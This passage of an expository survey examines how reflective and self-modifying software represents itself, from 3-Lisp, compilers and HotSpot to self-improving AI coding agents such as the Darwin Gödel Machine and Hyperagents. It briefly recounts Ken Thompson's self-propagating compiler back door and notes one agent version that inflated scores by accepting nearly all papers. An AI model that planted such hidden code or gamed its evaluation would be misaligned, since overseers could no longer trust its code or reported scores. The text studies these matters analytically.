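For example, a declarative version of the sorting program might contain the statement "sort any list of 1,000 items in at most 40,000 steps". By the earlier formulas, merge sort meets this limit and insertion sort doesn't, so the interpreter should choose merge sort. To find out which method meets the limit, it needs either a model of how each performs or the results of trials. If the limit were 5,000 steps, neither method would meet it, and the statement would be false whichever one the interpreter chose. For statements about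 a program's outputs, Rice's theorem also implies that no general method can check from the code whether the program complies.

When Maes wrote, a few people had tried to build such systems, but how far anyone could succeed was still an open question. Maes regarded procedural and declarative reflection as the ends of a continuum. A procedural representation is automatically accurate, but the program has to work out what a change would achieve. A declarative one states the goal directly, though it is accurate only if the interpreter can achieve that goal.

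Both kinds must clearly separate facts about the system from facts about its subject. Maes notes that in some object-oriented languages of the time, a data record for a book could have an "Author" entry that might mean either the author of the book or the programmer who created the record. Later languages separated the two with metaobject protocols and mirrors, which give a program separate interfaces for accessing itself.

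### What the theory leaves out

Smith stressed that reflection always depends on a theory, and that more than one theory can fit the same behaviour. Environments and continuations were originally concepts for explaining Lisp, and ordinary Lisp programs couldn't refer to them. 3-Lisp turned them into objects that programs can use. A designer who explained Lisp differently would have produced a reflective language with different objects.

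A program can't use the theory to reach anything the theory leaves out. Many metacircular interpreters represent the environment but not the continuation. In a reflective language built on one of those, a program could look up and change x, but it couldn't implement `catch` because it would have no continuation to save. According to des Rivières and Smith, 3-Lisp's interpreter covers variables and the order of events in error-free runs, but not error handling, the storage of data structures, or input and output. In an earlier draft, des Rivières (1983) also lists the recovery of unused memory among the omissions. When a 3-Lisp program is about to run out of memory, its representation of itself is accurate but contains no sign of the problem.

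Even a theory with fewer gaps would not give a program a complete, current view of itself. A reflective procedure receives the state of the level below as it was when the call began. It cannot access its own environment and continuation. Only another reflective procedure, one level higher, can access those, and that procedure has the same limitation.

An accurate representation also need not predict anything. Suppose a program is searching for a number with some property, and its continuation is "print the number and stop". This correctly describes what will happen to the result if there is one, and it is equally correct if no such number exists and the program never stops. The expression, environment and continuation may fully determine the rest of the run, but the limits on a program predicting its own output still apply.

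### Does 3-Lisp have a functional self-model?

3-Lisp is well suited to answering questions about how a program would behave if changed, which is what a functional self-model is for. Suppose a program is about to calculate 3 × 4/(x − 1), and a reflective procedure receives the text of this expression along with the current environment. The procedure can call the interpreter on the text with x set to 3 and keep the answer, 6, instead of passing it to the real continuation. It can do the same with x set to 5, which gives 3. It can then use these answers to choose a value for x and let the real run continue.

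An ordinary Lisp program could run the same text, but it would have to supply the values of all the other variables itself. Reflection lets the trial start from the program's actual state, which makes it a more useful simulation for a program that changes its approach partway through a task.

The trials have limits, some of which come from the theory. A trial run may never end. If the expression prints a message or overwrites a shared data structure, the effects are real, because 3-Lisp's representation of a run doesn't include a separate copy of the output or the data structure. The theory also doesn't cover running time, so a program would need an added way to count steps to compare the speed of two sorting methods.

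A 3-Lisp program therefore has a functional self-model only if it contains code that uses these materials to answer questions. The procedure that tries out values of x has a small self-model, while `quit` receives the same information but uses none of it. `punt` falls in between, since it redirects the run but doesn't predict anything. All three work on the right run because the interpreter always passes them the state of the program that called them, so none of them has to recognise that state as its own. In a 1986 paper on kinds of self-reference, Smith returned to the question of what such recognition would involve.

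Smith did not consider 3-Lisp fully reflective. A 3-Lisp program can set x to 3 or test whether x is 3, but it cannot assert that x is 3. A programmer can store the sentence "a cutoff of 108 is faster than 16" as data, but 3-Lisp doesn't treat it as a claim that could be true or false, or that should affect how the program sorts. Smith also held that the symbols in such a system refer to things only because people interpret them that way, but the causal links between the symbols and the program's execution have to exist inside the machine. A functional self-model as defined here needs only those links and a program that uses them, so 3-Lisp can support one even if Smith was right about meaning.

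## How much of themselves do working self-modifying programs represent?

3-Lisp gives a program access to almost all of its own execution state. Everyday self-modifying software usually represents much less of itself, and what it represents depends mainly on what it has to change.

### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler translates source code into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out directly. A self-hosting compiler is written in the language it compiles, so it can translate its own source. The main compilers for Go and Rust work this way.

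Suppose engineers add an optimisation that makes compiled programs run twice as fast. The old compiler, A, takes 60 seconds to compile the compiler's source. If we ignore the time that the optimisation itself takes, this happens:

| Compiler | Source | Compiled by | Programs it produces | Time to compile the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | An earlier compiler | Normal speed | 60 seconds |
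| B | New | A | Double speed | 60 seconds |
| C | New | B | Double speed | 30 seconds |
| D | New | C | Double speed | 30 seconds |

B contains the optimisation, but its machine code came from A, which lacks it. B therefore speeds up every program it compiles but still runs at the old speed. The compiler becomes faster only when B compiles the new source again and produces C. B and C translate programs the same way, so C and D should be identical. The build procedure for GCC, a widely used family of compilers, compares these two versions to catch errors.

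A self-hosting compiler takes a complete description of itself as input but treats it like any other program. It does not represent its own speed or which optimisation would help. People decide what to change and edit the source.

The source can also be an inaccurate description of the running compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program. When it compiles its own source, it adds the code for both steps to the new compiler. An engineer can then delete every trace of the trick from the source, and each new compiler will still contain it. Comparing C with D would not reveal it, because both would have the same hidden code.

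### Virtual machines that recompile running programs

A just-in-time compiler translates parts of a program while the program runs. HotSpot, the standard Java virtual machine, starts by interpreting a program, which is slow but needs no preparation. It then compiles the methods (Java's term for procedures) that run most often.

Compiling a method is worthwhile only if the program will use it enough in future. Microsoft's *How Tiered Compilation works in OpenJDK* (2023) points out that predicting this is a version of the halting problem. The practical solution is to assume that a method that has already run many times will run many more. The rule in OpenJDK's source code uses two counters, one for calls to the method and one for repetitions of its loops. A method qualifies if it passes either of two tests, which have these default thresholds:

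| | Quick compiler, with full profiling | Optimising compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1: calls | 200 | 5,000 |
| Test 2: calls | 100 | 600 |
| Test 2: calls plus loop repetitions | 2,000 | 15,000 |

For example, a method whose loop repeats 20 times per call qualifies for the quick compiler after about 100 calls, when its calls and loop repeats total 2,100. It qualifies for the optimising compiler after about 715 calls. HotSpot also raises or lowers all the thresholds according to how many methods are waiting for its compilers, so it measures part of its own workload as well as the program's behaviour.

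Without these counters, HotSpot could compile everything. When Microsoft tried this on a program that only prints "Hello World", the running time rose from 0.020 to 0.890 seconds.

While a method runs in the interpreter or in quickly compiled code, HotSpot also records details such as which branches it takes and what types of object it meets. The optimising compiler uses these records to make guesses. Suppose a drawing program has calculated the areas of thousands of shapes, all of them circles. The compiler can prepare code for circles only, with a type guard in front:

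```
if shape is a circle:
    return 3.14159 * r * r
else:
    go back to the interpreter
```

If a square turns up, HotSpot leaves the compiled code and continues in the interpreter from the same point in the method. It can do this because the compiler stores a map from the interpreter's variables to where the compiled code keeps their values. Red Hat's *How the JIT compiler boosts Java performance in OpenJDK* (2021) explains that after wrongly guessing that an object is never missing, HotSpot records the failure, discards the compiled code, and checks the record before making the same guess again.

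Some guesses don't need a guard. If a class has no subclasses, a call to one of its methods can have only one destination, so the compiled code can go straight there. HotSpot records that the code depends on this fact. If the program later loads a subclass, HotSpot checks these records and withdraws any code that is no longer valid.

HotSpot's representation of a program is therefore a set of counts, observations and assumptions. Full profiling makes a method run about 30% slower than basic profiling does, so if the optimising compiler has a long queue, HotSpot postpones full profiling until the queue shrinks. It stops all profiling of a method once the optimising compiler has compiled it.

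These records don't describe what a method is for. HotSpot can compile insertion sort into very fast machine code, but it can't determine that merge sort would be better.

### Replacing code in a running system

Engineers at Ericsson developed the language Erlang for telephone exchanges, which must keep working during upgrades. An Erlang system consists of many processes, each with its own data, or state. Erlang/OTP's *Compilation and Code Loading* explains that the system can hold two versions of each module of code, labelled current and old.

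A process running the old version of a module keeps running it until it makes a call that includes the module's name, such as `m:loop()`, which always runs the current version. If someone loads a third version, the system ends any process still running the oldest one.

New code may also need a different kind of state. Suppose a sorting service keeps one cutoff, 16, and its next version keeps separate cutoffs for numbers and for text. A function called `code_change` converts the state:

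```
code_change(_OldVersion, Cutoff, _Extra) ->
    {ok, {Cutoff, Cutoff}}.
```

The process then continues with `{16, 16}`. cloudstreet-dev's *Hot Code Reloading* warns that if the function doesn't convert the state, processes crash when the new code tries to use the old data. Erlang tracks which version each process is running, but it has no representation of what the number 16 means, so a programmer has to write the conversion.

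A module can also name a function to run as it loads, for example to check that a file it needs is available. If this function fails, the system discards the new version and keeps the current one. Before release 19, such a failure turned the working version into old code, which left no version that other modules could call.

### Metaobjects and mirrors

The Common Lisp Object System (CLOS) represents a program's classes and methods as objects, known as metaobjects, which the program can inspect and change. Its metaobject protocol specifies which procedures the system uses to carry out basic operations, such as reading a field of an object. Programmers can supply their own versions of these procedures. The following code counts every read from objects whose class is of a kind called `counted-class`:

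```
(defmethod slot-value-using-class :before
    ((class counted-class) object slot)
  (incf *reads*))
```

The program has changed what reading a field does without changing the code that reads fields. Causal connection also extends to existing objects. If a program adds a field to a class, CLOS updates each object of that class by the time the program next uses any of that object's fields. A programmer can supply a function to fill in the new field, much like `code_change` in Erlang.

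Bracha and Ungar (2004), in *Mirrors*, distinguish three reflective powers. Introspection is the ability of a program to examine its own structure. Self-modification, in their narrower sense, is the ability to change that structure, and intercession is the ability to change how the language itself works. They rated several systems:

| System | Introspection | Self-modification | Intercession |
|---|---|---|---|
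| Java's built-in reflection | Yes | No | No |
| Java Debug Interface | Yes | Limited | No |
| Strongtalk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smalltalk | Yes | Yes | Very limited |
| Self | Yes | Yes | Very limited |
| CLOS | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In many languages these powers are part of ordinary objects. Any object can return its class, and the class gives access to the reflective system. Classes also do everyday work such as creating objects, so it is hard to show that a program never uses reflection, and hard to remove reflection safely. Bracha (2010), in *Through the Looking Glass Darkly*, considers this mixing of roles worst in Smalltalk and CLOS.

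Bracha and Ungar's solution is to move reflection into separate objects called mirrors. Compare two ways to find the parent class of a car's class:

```
myCar.getClass().getSuperclass()
Reflection.reflect(myCar).getClass().getSuperclass()
```

The second line first obtains a mirror from `Reflection`. If a program never refers to `Reflection` or another entry point, engineers can leave out the reflective system, which saves memory on small devices. They can also add or remove the system while the program runs, which Bracha and Ungar consider useful for security.

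A mirror can also represent a program in another process or on another machine. Ungar was developing a virtual machine called Klein that had no reflective interface of its own. A separate program inspected it through mirrors over a network connection. Klein could run without access to any description of itself, and its developers could still use one to debug it.

Mirrors can make changes safer too. In Strongtalk, a program edits copies of its code units and then installs all the copies in one step. Installing the edits one at a time could leave the program running a mixture of old and new code that doesn't work.

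Even these representations leave a lot out. Most languages, including those with the mirror systems that Bracha and Ungar describe, have no objects that represent the individual statements inside a method.

### Systems with a model of their own architecture

A service that runs on many machines may need to change which machines it uses and how they connect. Engineers often build such a service in two parts, a managed system that does the work and a managing system that adjusts it. The managing system repeats four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge, so engineers call the loop MAPE-K. According to *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), this knowledge typically consists of models that the system keeps while it runs.

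Garlan, Cheng and colleagues (2004), in *Rainbow*, present a reusable managing system. Its model is a graph of components, such as clients and servers, and the connections between them. It includes properties such as load and response time, along with constraints that limit the permitted changes. For example, every client must connect to exactly one group of servers. Probes measure the running system, gauges use the measurements to update the model, and effectors carry out changes. One strategy works roughly like this:

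```
if a client's response time is too long:
    if its server group is overloaded:
        add a server to the group
    else if its connection is too slow:
        move the client to a better group
```

Garlan and colleagues tested Rainbow on an overloaded network where responses were supposed to take less than two seconds. Without Rainbow, once a client's delay rose above two seconds, it stayed there. With Rainbow, delays soon returned to normal. Rainbow took several seconds to detect a problem and several more to fix it, so it is better suited to lasting problems than to brief ones.

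That comparison was with a system that didn't adapt at all. Cámara, Correia and colleagues (2015) gave Rainbow a harder test in *Incorporating Architecture-Based Self-Adaptation into an Adaptive Industrial Software System*, using commercial software that collects data from wind and solar plants and already had built-in ways to adapt. One of these methods starts more polling processes, which request data from devices, when requests pile up.

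The experiment lasted 40 minutes and used 100 simulated data streams. From minute 10 to minute 20, the team delayed the responses of a quarter of the streams by two seconds. The original software's throughput fell from 200–250 requests per second to 0–50, and recovered only when the delays ended. A version in which Rainbow copied the original rules did no better.

The team then changed Rainbow's rules so that it checked more often and could start more polling processes. This version also slowed down at first, but it recovered within 200 seconds, while the streams were still slow. The improvement therefore required better rules and more polling processes, rather than coming from the model alone.

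The model did make the rules easier to change. Revising them took only minutes, while engineers typically needed about two working days to tune the original mechanisms for a new site. But adapting the software to Rainbow had first taken 145 hours, and setting up Rainbow had taken another 91.

The model also made it practical to add a new kind of change, spreading work across machines automatically. Each copy of the original software had no information about the others, and its developers had given up on adding this ability. Rainbow's model covered all the machines, and the team added the ability in about 57 hours.

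Rainbow's model describes the system that Rainbow manages, but not Rainbow itself. Together, the two systems have a partial self-model that leaves out the part that makes the decisions.

Later work has kept the loop and made parts of it easier to build or more flexible. *mRUBiS* (2018) provides a simulated online system with an architecture model and causal connection, so that researchers can compare adaptation methods without first building their own. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) uses the loop to organise research on language models and other generative AI in self-adaptive systems.

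*The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) proposes a loop to adjust about ten settings in the software that runs language models for users. It suggests judging new settings from records of past sessions instead of testing every candidate live. It also raises the question of whether one controller should adjust all the settings together. If the best value for each setting depends little on the others, separate controllers would be enough, and a model of the whole system would add needless complexity.

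### Enough for the changes they make

| System | What it represents | What it changes | What keeps the two in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosting compiler | Its full source | Its machine code | Compiling again |
| HotSpot | Counts, types seen and assumptions | Machine code of busy methods | Guards and records of dependencies |
| Erlang | The version each process is running | Modules and process state | Calls by module name, and `code_change` |
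| CLOS | Classes and methods | Classes, methods and basic operations | The system runs from the metaobjects |
| Rainbow | Components, connections and loads | Servers and connections | Probes, gauges and effectors |

Apart from the compiler, these systems represent only part of themselves, mainly what they change. HotSpot and Rainbow choose their own changes, so they also represent the measurements that guide those choices. In Erlang and CLOS, a programmer usually chooses the changes. All four systems update or check their representations while they run.

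The compiler has the fullest self-description but selects none of its own improvements. HotSpot improves programs automatically, using little more than counters and lists of types. This is enough because its designers decided in advance which kinds of change it can make and wrote the rules that connect each measurement to a change.

Maes notes in *Computational reflection* that no representation contains complete information about what it represents, and that every system has a kernel it cannot make explicit and modifiable if it is to keep running. For example, HotSpot can't discard the code that returns control to the interpreter while it relies on that code to recover from a wrong assumption.

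### When the representation is wrong

If these systems depend on a small but accurate representation, errors in it should cause trouble. Cámara et al. (2014), in *Testing the robustness of controllers for self-adaptive systems*, checked this by corrupting the messages that Rainbow received from its probes while it managed a news website. For example, they swapped the names of two measurements or replaced dates with impossible ones such as 29 February 1985. Of 209 tests, 108 exposed a problem. In 97.3% of these cases, Rainbow carried on without reporting an error, usually with a wrong or missing value in its model.

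A stale check caused a much larger failure in October 2025, at Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. It affected DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's system for translating names into addresses. A program called the Planner regularly produces new plans for these addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes what went wrong:

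1. Enactor A confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force, and began to apply it. Unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of them.
3. Enactor A, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the newer plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one.
4. Enactor B's clean-up routine deleted the old plan because of its age, although it was now in use. This removed every address for the service's main name.

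The missing plan also prevented the Enactors from applying any others, so the system couldn't repair itself. Engineers had to intervene and took more than two and a half hours to restore the DNS information.

Enactor A checked its representation at run time, but too early, whereas HotSpot's type guard runs immediately before the code that depends on it. If Enactor A had compared the two plans and replaced the current one in one indivisible step, it would have rejected its own plan. The clean-up routine relied on a plan's age, which was a poor substitute for checking which plan was in use.

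Later that day, another automatic system at AWS acted on inaccurate information about itself. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, regularly test whether each machine is healthy. Because of delays elsewhere, some new machines entered service before their network settings arrived, so healthy machines could fail the test. The system removed them, restored them when they passed, and removed them again. This overloaded the testing system, which led the load balancers to lose still more capacity.

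Engineers stopped the automatic removals, and the healthy machines returned to service. AWS then began working on a limit to how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed tests. The limit will reduce the damage when the tests are wrong.

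## What do self-improving AI agents represent about themselves?

HotSpot and Rainbow can make only the kinds of changes their designers planned for. An AI agent built around a language model has much more freedom, because the model can write new code for the agent's tools, instructions and memory. The model decides what to write mainly from the agent's source code and a record of test results.

### An archive of coding agents

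*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a population of coding agents that rewrite their own code. A coding agent is a program that gives a language model a programming task and lets it run commands and edit files until the task is finished. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving the change is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

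The system starts with one simple agent and repeats four steps:

1. A fixed procedure picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. A language model receives the parent's source code and the record of a task the parent attempted, and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal by editing its own code, which produces a new agent.
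4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and ways to handle long inputs.

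The model that proposes improvements gets far more information than the random tuner of a sorting cutoff. Its input includes the agent's code, a log of the agent's actions, the solution the agent submitted and the results of tests that were hidden from the agent during the task. But the prompt always refers to "the coding agent", so the model can diagnose problems in the code without identifying that code as part of the same system as itself.

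The design depends on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible for coding agents, since modifying their own code is a programming task. It would fail for an agent that writes poetry, because getting better at writing poems doesn't make an agent better at editing code.

### What a hyperagent can read and change

*Hyperagents* drops this assumption. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program. Since the meta agent is part of the program, it can also rewrite itself.

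The meta agent receives the location of the program's files, the location of past evaluation results, and the number of rounds left. Of these, the first meta agent's prompt includes only the file location, along with an instruction to modify any part of the codebase there. It includes nothing about what the agent is for or the fact that the codebase is the agent's own.

| Part of the system | The agent's access in the main experiments |
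|---|---|
| Source code of both parts, including prompts, tools and memory | Can read and change |
| Earlier versions and their results on training tasks | Can read |
| Number of rounds left | Receives, but can't change the limit |
| Procedures for evaluating agents and choosing parents | Can't change |
| Final test tasks | Can't read or change |
| Weights of the language model | Can't read or change |

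The last row shows the most important gap. The agent's reasoning happens in a language model that runs on a company's computers. In the agent's source code, this model appears only as an instruction to send it text and wait for the reply. The agent therefore has a complete description of its scaffold but almost no description of the model that determines how it uses that information.

The procedure for choosing parents also affects what the system becomes. It gives each agent a weight of

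1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores, and n is its number of working offspring. Suppose m is 0.6. An agent that scores 0.6 and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 0.5 and has none gets about 0.27. The weaker agent is more likely to be the next parent because the system has explored it less.

In a side experiment, the agents could rewrite this procedure, starting from random choice. In every run, they wrote rules that balanced choosing high-scoring agents with trying unexplored ones. The average test score across two tasks was 0.491 in these runs, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own procedure, but these differences were not statistically significant.

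### What the results measure

The main experiments used two tasks in the same run. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot while the robot learns to move. The agents practised writing formulas for walking forward, but in the final test they had to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible.

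The researchers ran each version of the system five times, for 100 rounds per run. The table gives median test scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent frozen | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
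| Hyperagents without the archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The full system did significantly better than every version except the last. So being able to change the meta agent helps, and so does keeping old versions to return to.

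The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review overstates how much the agents learned about judging papers. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. For example, one later version accepted 99% of the papers and was correct on 49% of them. Learning the format therefore accounts for most of the gain, and better judgement for about 0.2.

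The format problem could affect the robot scores too. If an agent got none of its first ten papers right, the system stopped testing it and gave it zero on all remaining tasks, including the robot ones. Progress on robots would have been hard to detect in a run that never solved the format problem.

An experiment on grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems gives better evidence that the meta agents themselves improved. The researchers took hyperagents from the first two tasks, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a good grader. They also tried transferring only one part of each hyperagent:

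| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in test score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| The task agent | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| The meta agent | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, but that benefit may be mainly speed. When the meta agents could keep changing over 200 rounds, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 and those with earlier experience reached 0.640, which is not a significant difference.

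### Notes that the agents kept

Among other differences, the experienced meta agents had more information about themselves than the first one, and they had collected it without being asked. One wrote code that calculated its success rate from past results and added the rate to its own prompt. Another wrote a tracker that compared the average score of the last five versions with that of the five before. Some planned around the time left, with bold changes early and cautious ones near the end.

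One agent wrote a check for one-sided answers. The check caught the version that accepted 99% of papers, and accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after a correction.

Agents also gave themselves a memory file. One set of entries runs roughly as follows:

- Version 55 was right about 63% of papers, but it was too harsh and accepted only 25%.
- Version 64 was right about 61% and accepted 53%, which was a better balance.
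- Version 66 was right about only 52% and accepted 94%, because the changes in version 65 had gone too far.
- The next version should have explicit reasons for rejection. The target is 62–64% accuracy, with 55–65% of papers rejected.

By the definition used here, this is a small functional self-model. The agent uses the first three entries to answer questions about how its versions behave. The last entry contains a rough prediction of how the program would behave if changed, which the tracker cannot provide.

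The agents also learned by experiment how their most opaque part, the language model whose weights they could not read, responds to instructions. Version 39 tried to improve its reviews by telling the model to be rigorous and critical. Later analysis found that such instructions worked unreliably, and version 54 recorded the rule "use structured processes, not attitude instructions". The agents then had the model list a paper's weaknesses before applying fixed rules for acceptance.

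These notes could be wrong. The agent often changed several things at once, so its explanation of why a version got worse is only a hypothesis. Its targets are useful as predictions only if it tends to meet them. One would measure the quality of the self-model by comparing many targets with the scores that followed.

The experiments also don't isolate the value of self-knowledge. Freezing the meta agent limits what the program can edit, but it also fixes a prompt that doesn't mention past results. Transferring an experienced meta agent also transfers its prompts, tools and tracking code together. A direct test would give agents the same power to edit themselves but different information. One group could receive its own past results, another the results of an unrelated agent, and a third none.

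*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer to varying the information available to an agent. It considers coding agents with a fixed language model, whose changes to their own source code can be inspected before anyone tests the new version on tasks. Inspection can reveal how a change works but, according to the paper, doesn't establish what the new agent can do. Past results provide evidence of that, so a full comparison would need groups of agents given only the code, only the results, or both.

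### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents favour parents that do well on tasks. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. They proposed pooling the test results of the agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

estimated value of an agent = tasks passed by its clade / tasks attempted by its clade

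Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its three offspring pass 3, 2 and 3. Agent B passes only 4, but its offspring pass 6, 7 and 7. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B as the next parent, because B's clade (B and its offspring) has passed 24 of 40 tasks, or 60%, while A's has passed 14 of 40, or 35%.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, this estimate correlated with long-term improvement at 0.78 and 0.63 on two benchmarks, while the measures that two earlier systems used correlated at 0.27 to 0.44. The new system scored 56.7% on SWE-bench, higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine, and used less than half the computing time.

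Wang and colleagues also define an ideal version of the measure, the best performance one can expect from an agent's clade by the end of the search. They prove that a system with access to this ideal measure could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine in this setting. The result assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that each modification uses one unit of a fixed budget while searching for proofs uses none.

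The ideal measure describes how an agent would turn out if it kept changing itself, as a very good functional self-model would. The practical estimate is much more limited because it is based only on counts of passes and failures, and it gives no information about a change that no descendant has tried. The search procedure can also use the estimate without giving the agents any new information about themselves. The improvement over earlier systems came from a better evaluation signal.

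### Agents that change their weights

Some newer systems also change the language model. *SIA* (2026) describes an agent that first edits its scaffold and then, once the gains from those edits level off, trains the model's weights. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tests how well agents can choose training data that improves a language model across several subjects. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse than weight changes, but less stable.

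An agent can change its weights without understanding them. It can select examples, and a training procedure can then adjust billions of numbers to fit those examples better. The agent needs a way to start the training and some measure of whether it helped. It may learn that certain examples improve its mathematics, but this is a model of how training affects its behaviour rather than a description of its weights. An agent can have more power over its weights than over its scaffold while representing the weights in much less detail.

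There is reason to expect agents with frozen weights to reach a limit. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that any fixed model has a best result it could achieve with the scaffolds it can build. Improving on that result would require changing the model. Nobody has measured this limit, and the paper warns that frozen weights alone don't guarantee that an agent's improvements will soon level off, because the scaffold can keep expanding what the model can reach.

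### Is there an introspection threshold?

Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind the Darwin Gödel Machine) argue that lasting self-improvement requires a system to pass an "introspection threshold". Errors build up and progress stops in a system below the threshold, whereas each version of a system above it can produce a better one without human help. They take the idea from von Neumann, who thought machines below a certain complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves.

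Zhang and colleagues define an introspective program as one that recovers its own source code, simulates it for at most T steps, evaluates the record of the simulation, and outputs a modified version of itself. Let h(p) be the modified version that this procedure produces from a program p. They use the recursion theorem to obtain a program z that behaves identically to h(z), as in the earlier result about automatic editors. But they measure improvement by what a program computes, so h(z) would be no better than z. They need a program z that outputs h(z), which Kleene's original form of the theorem provides. Their formal appendix builds such a program directly from a stored description, so this problem doesn't affect the theorems there.

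The simulation is also limited, because its record can end before the simulated copy evaluates or modifies anything. Suppose T is 1,000 and the program takes 100 steps to recover its code. The copy also spends 100 steps recovering its code and then starts simulating itself. It has 900 steps left for a simulation that needs at least 1,000, if each simulated step takes at least one real step, so the record ends during this inner simulation. A larger T doesn't help, because the inner simulation gets longer as well. For the simulation to be useful, the program would have to do its ordinary work first, or simulate its problem-solving part separately.

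#### What the theorems establish

The first main theorem is that an introspective program can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of changes. In the proof, the program tries one string after another, with an evaluator that accepts everything, until it contains the code of the target program, and then outputs that code. It doesn't use introspection to choose the changes. The proof requires a self-description and the ability to produce a successor, but not a functional self-model.

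Only the second theorem supports the claim that self-modification requires a self-model. It concerns systems that can write any content into any part of their own code, leave the rest unchanged, and still be able to modify themselves afterwards. No program can literally do this, since writing "output 5" over the whole program leaves nothing that can make further changes. The condition therefore has to exclude edits that remove the program's ability to modify itself.

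The next step in the proof is an edit that changes nothing. To make this edit, the system must output a successor identical to itself, so it must be able to produce its complete source. It must therefore store a description of its body and expand that description when needed, as the Python quine does.

This argument assumes that a system modifies itself by writing out a whole successor, but ordinary programs can overwrite part of their code in memory. If a program changes its cutoff from 16 to 108 at a known address, the rest of the code stays in place and the program never has to copy it. An edit that changes nothing requires no work. Zhang and colleagues could reply that the memory supplies the unchanged code from outside the program, but then almost no software would count as self-contained.

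The theorem explicitly excludes systems that get their own code from the environment and systems that change at random instead of computing their changes. The first exception covers the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, which read their code from files, and the second covers the mutations in Tierra. Zhang and colleagues place both kinds of system below the threshold because they depend on outside help. The threshold is therefore a condition for independence, and systems below it can still improve.

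#### Evidence for a threshold

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the recursion theorem doesn't prove that a threshold exists. The theorem applies equally to useful and useless tasks. The short program that adds one to a number in its own text can obtain and edit its complete source but never gets better at anything.

Their paper reviews studies of language models and reports no new experiments. It concludes that current models have only partial and unreliable knowledge of how they work. It also points out that many self-improving systems soon level off. A poor self-model is one possible cause, but Zhang and colleagues note that models can deteriorate when they train on AI-generated text, even with a perfect self-model. Hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred rounds, and *Hyperagents* suggests that this may be due to the fixed set of tasks and the fixed evaluation.

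They leave open whether the threshold would be sharp or gradual. If a self-model helps mainly by saving trials, a gradual effect seems more likely, because a model that rejects half of the bad changes is already useful and one that rejects 95% is more useful. For the threshold to be sharp, something else would have to prevent further improvement until the self-model is nearly complete.

### A self-model built from records

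Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a less demanding kind of self-model. Yang's agent would keep records about itself, including its identity, goals, abilities, permissions, current task and history. It would consult them before acting and update them afterwards. Yang calls such an agent self-aware but does not claim it would be conscious. The paper proposes a design that Yang had not built.

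Yang worries that a language model can easily produce a convincing but false account of itself. The main safeguard is that the agent can't write the most important records. A signed file records the agent's version, a separate service lists its permissions, and test results determine its estimated abilities. The language model can interpret these records and suggest updates. A hyperagent's memory file lacks this protection because the agent writes both the results and the explanations.

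Yang's agent would keep a separate estimate of its ability for each type of task. In the simplest version, it starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After eight real successes and two real failures, its estimated chance of success is 9/12, or 75%. If the language model or the tools change, the agent must lower its confidence in the old estimate or test itself again, because those results came from an earlier version.

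Before each modification, the agent would also predict how the change will affect its quality of work, independence, cost, risk and range of tasks. Tests would then measure the actual effects, and the distance between the predicted and measured effects would indicate how well the agent understands its own improvement. Suppose it expects quality to rise by 5 points and cost to stay the same, but quality rises by 1 and cost by 3. If its other predictions are correct, the error is √(4² + 3²) = 5. Large errors would reduce the agent's freedom to choose its own changes.

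This would turn the target in the hyperagent's memory into a regular test of a functional self-model. It doesn't require the agent to have a complete description of itself or to simulate its own code. Yang's agent would, by design, fail Zhang and colleagues' self-containment condition, because other services supply much of its information about itself.

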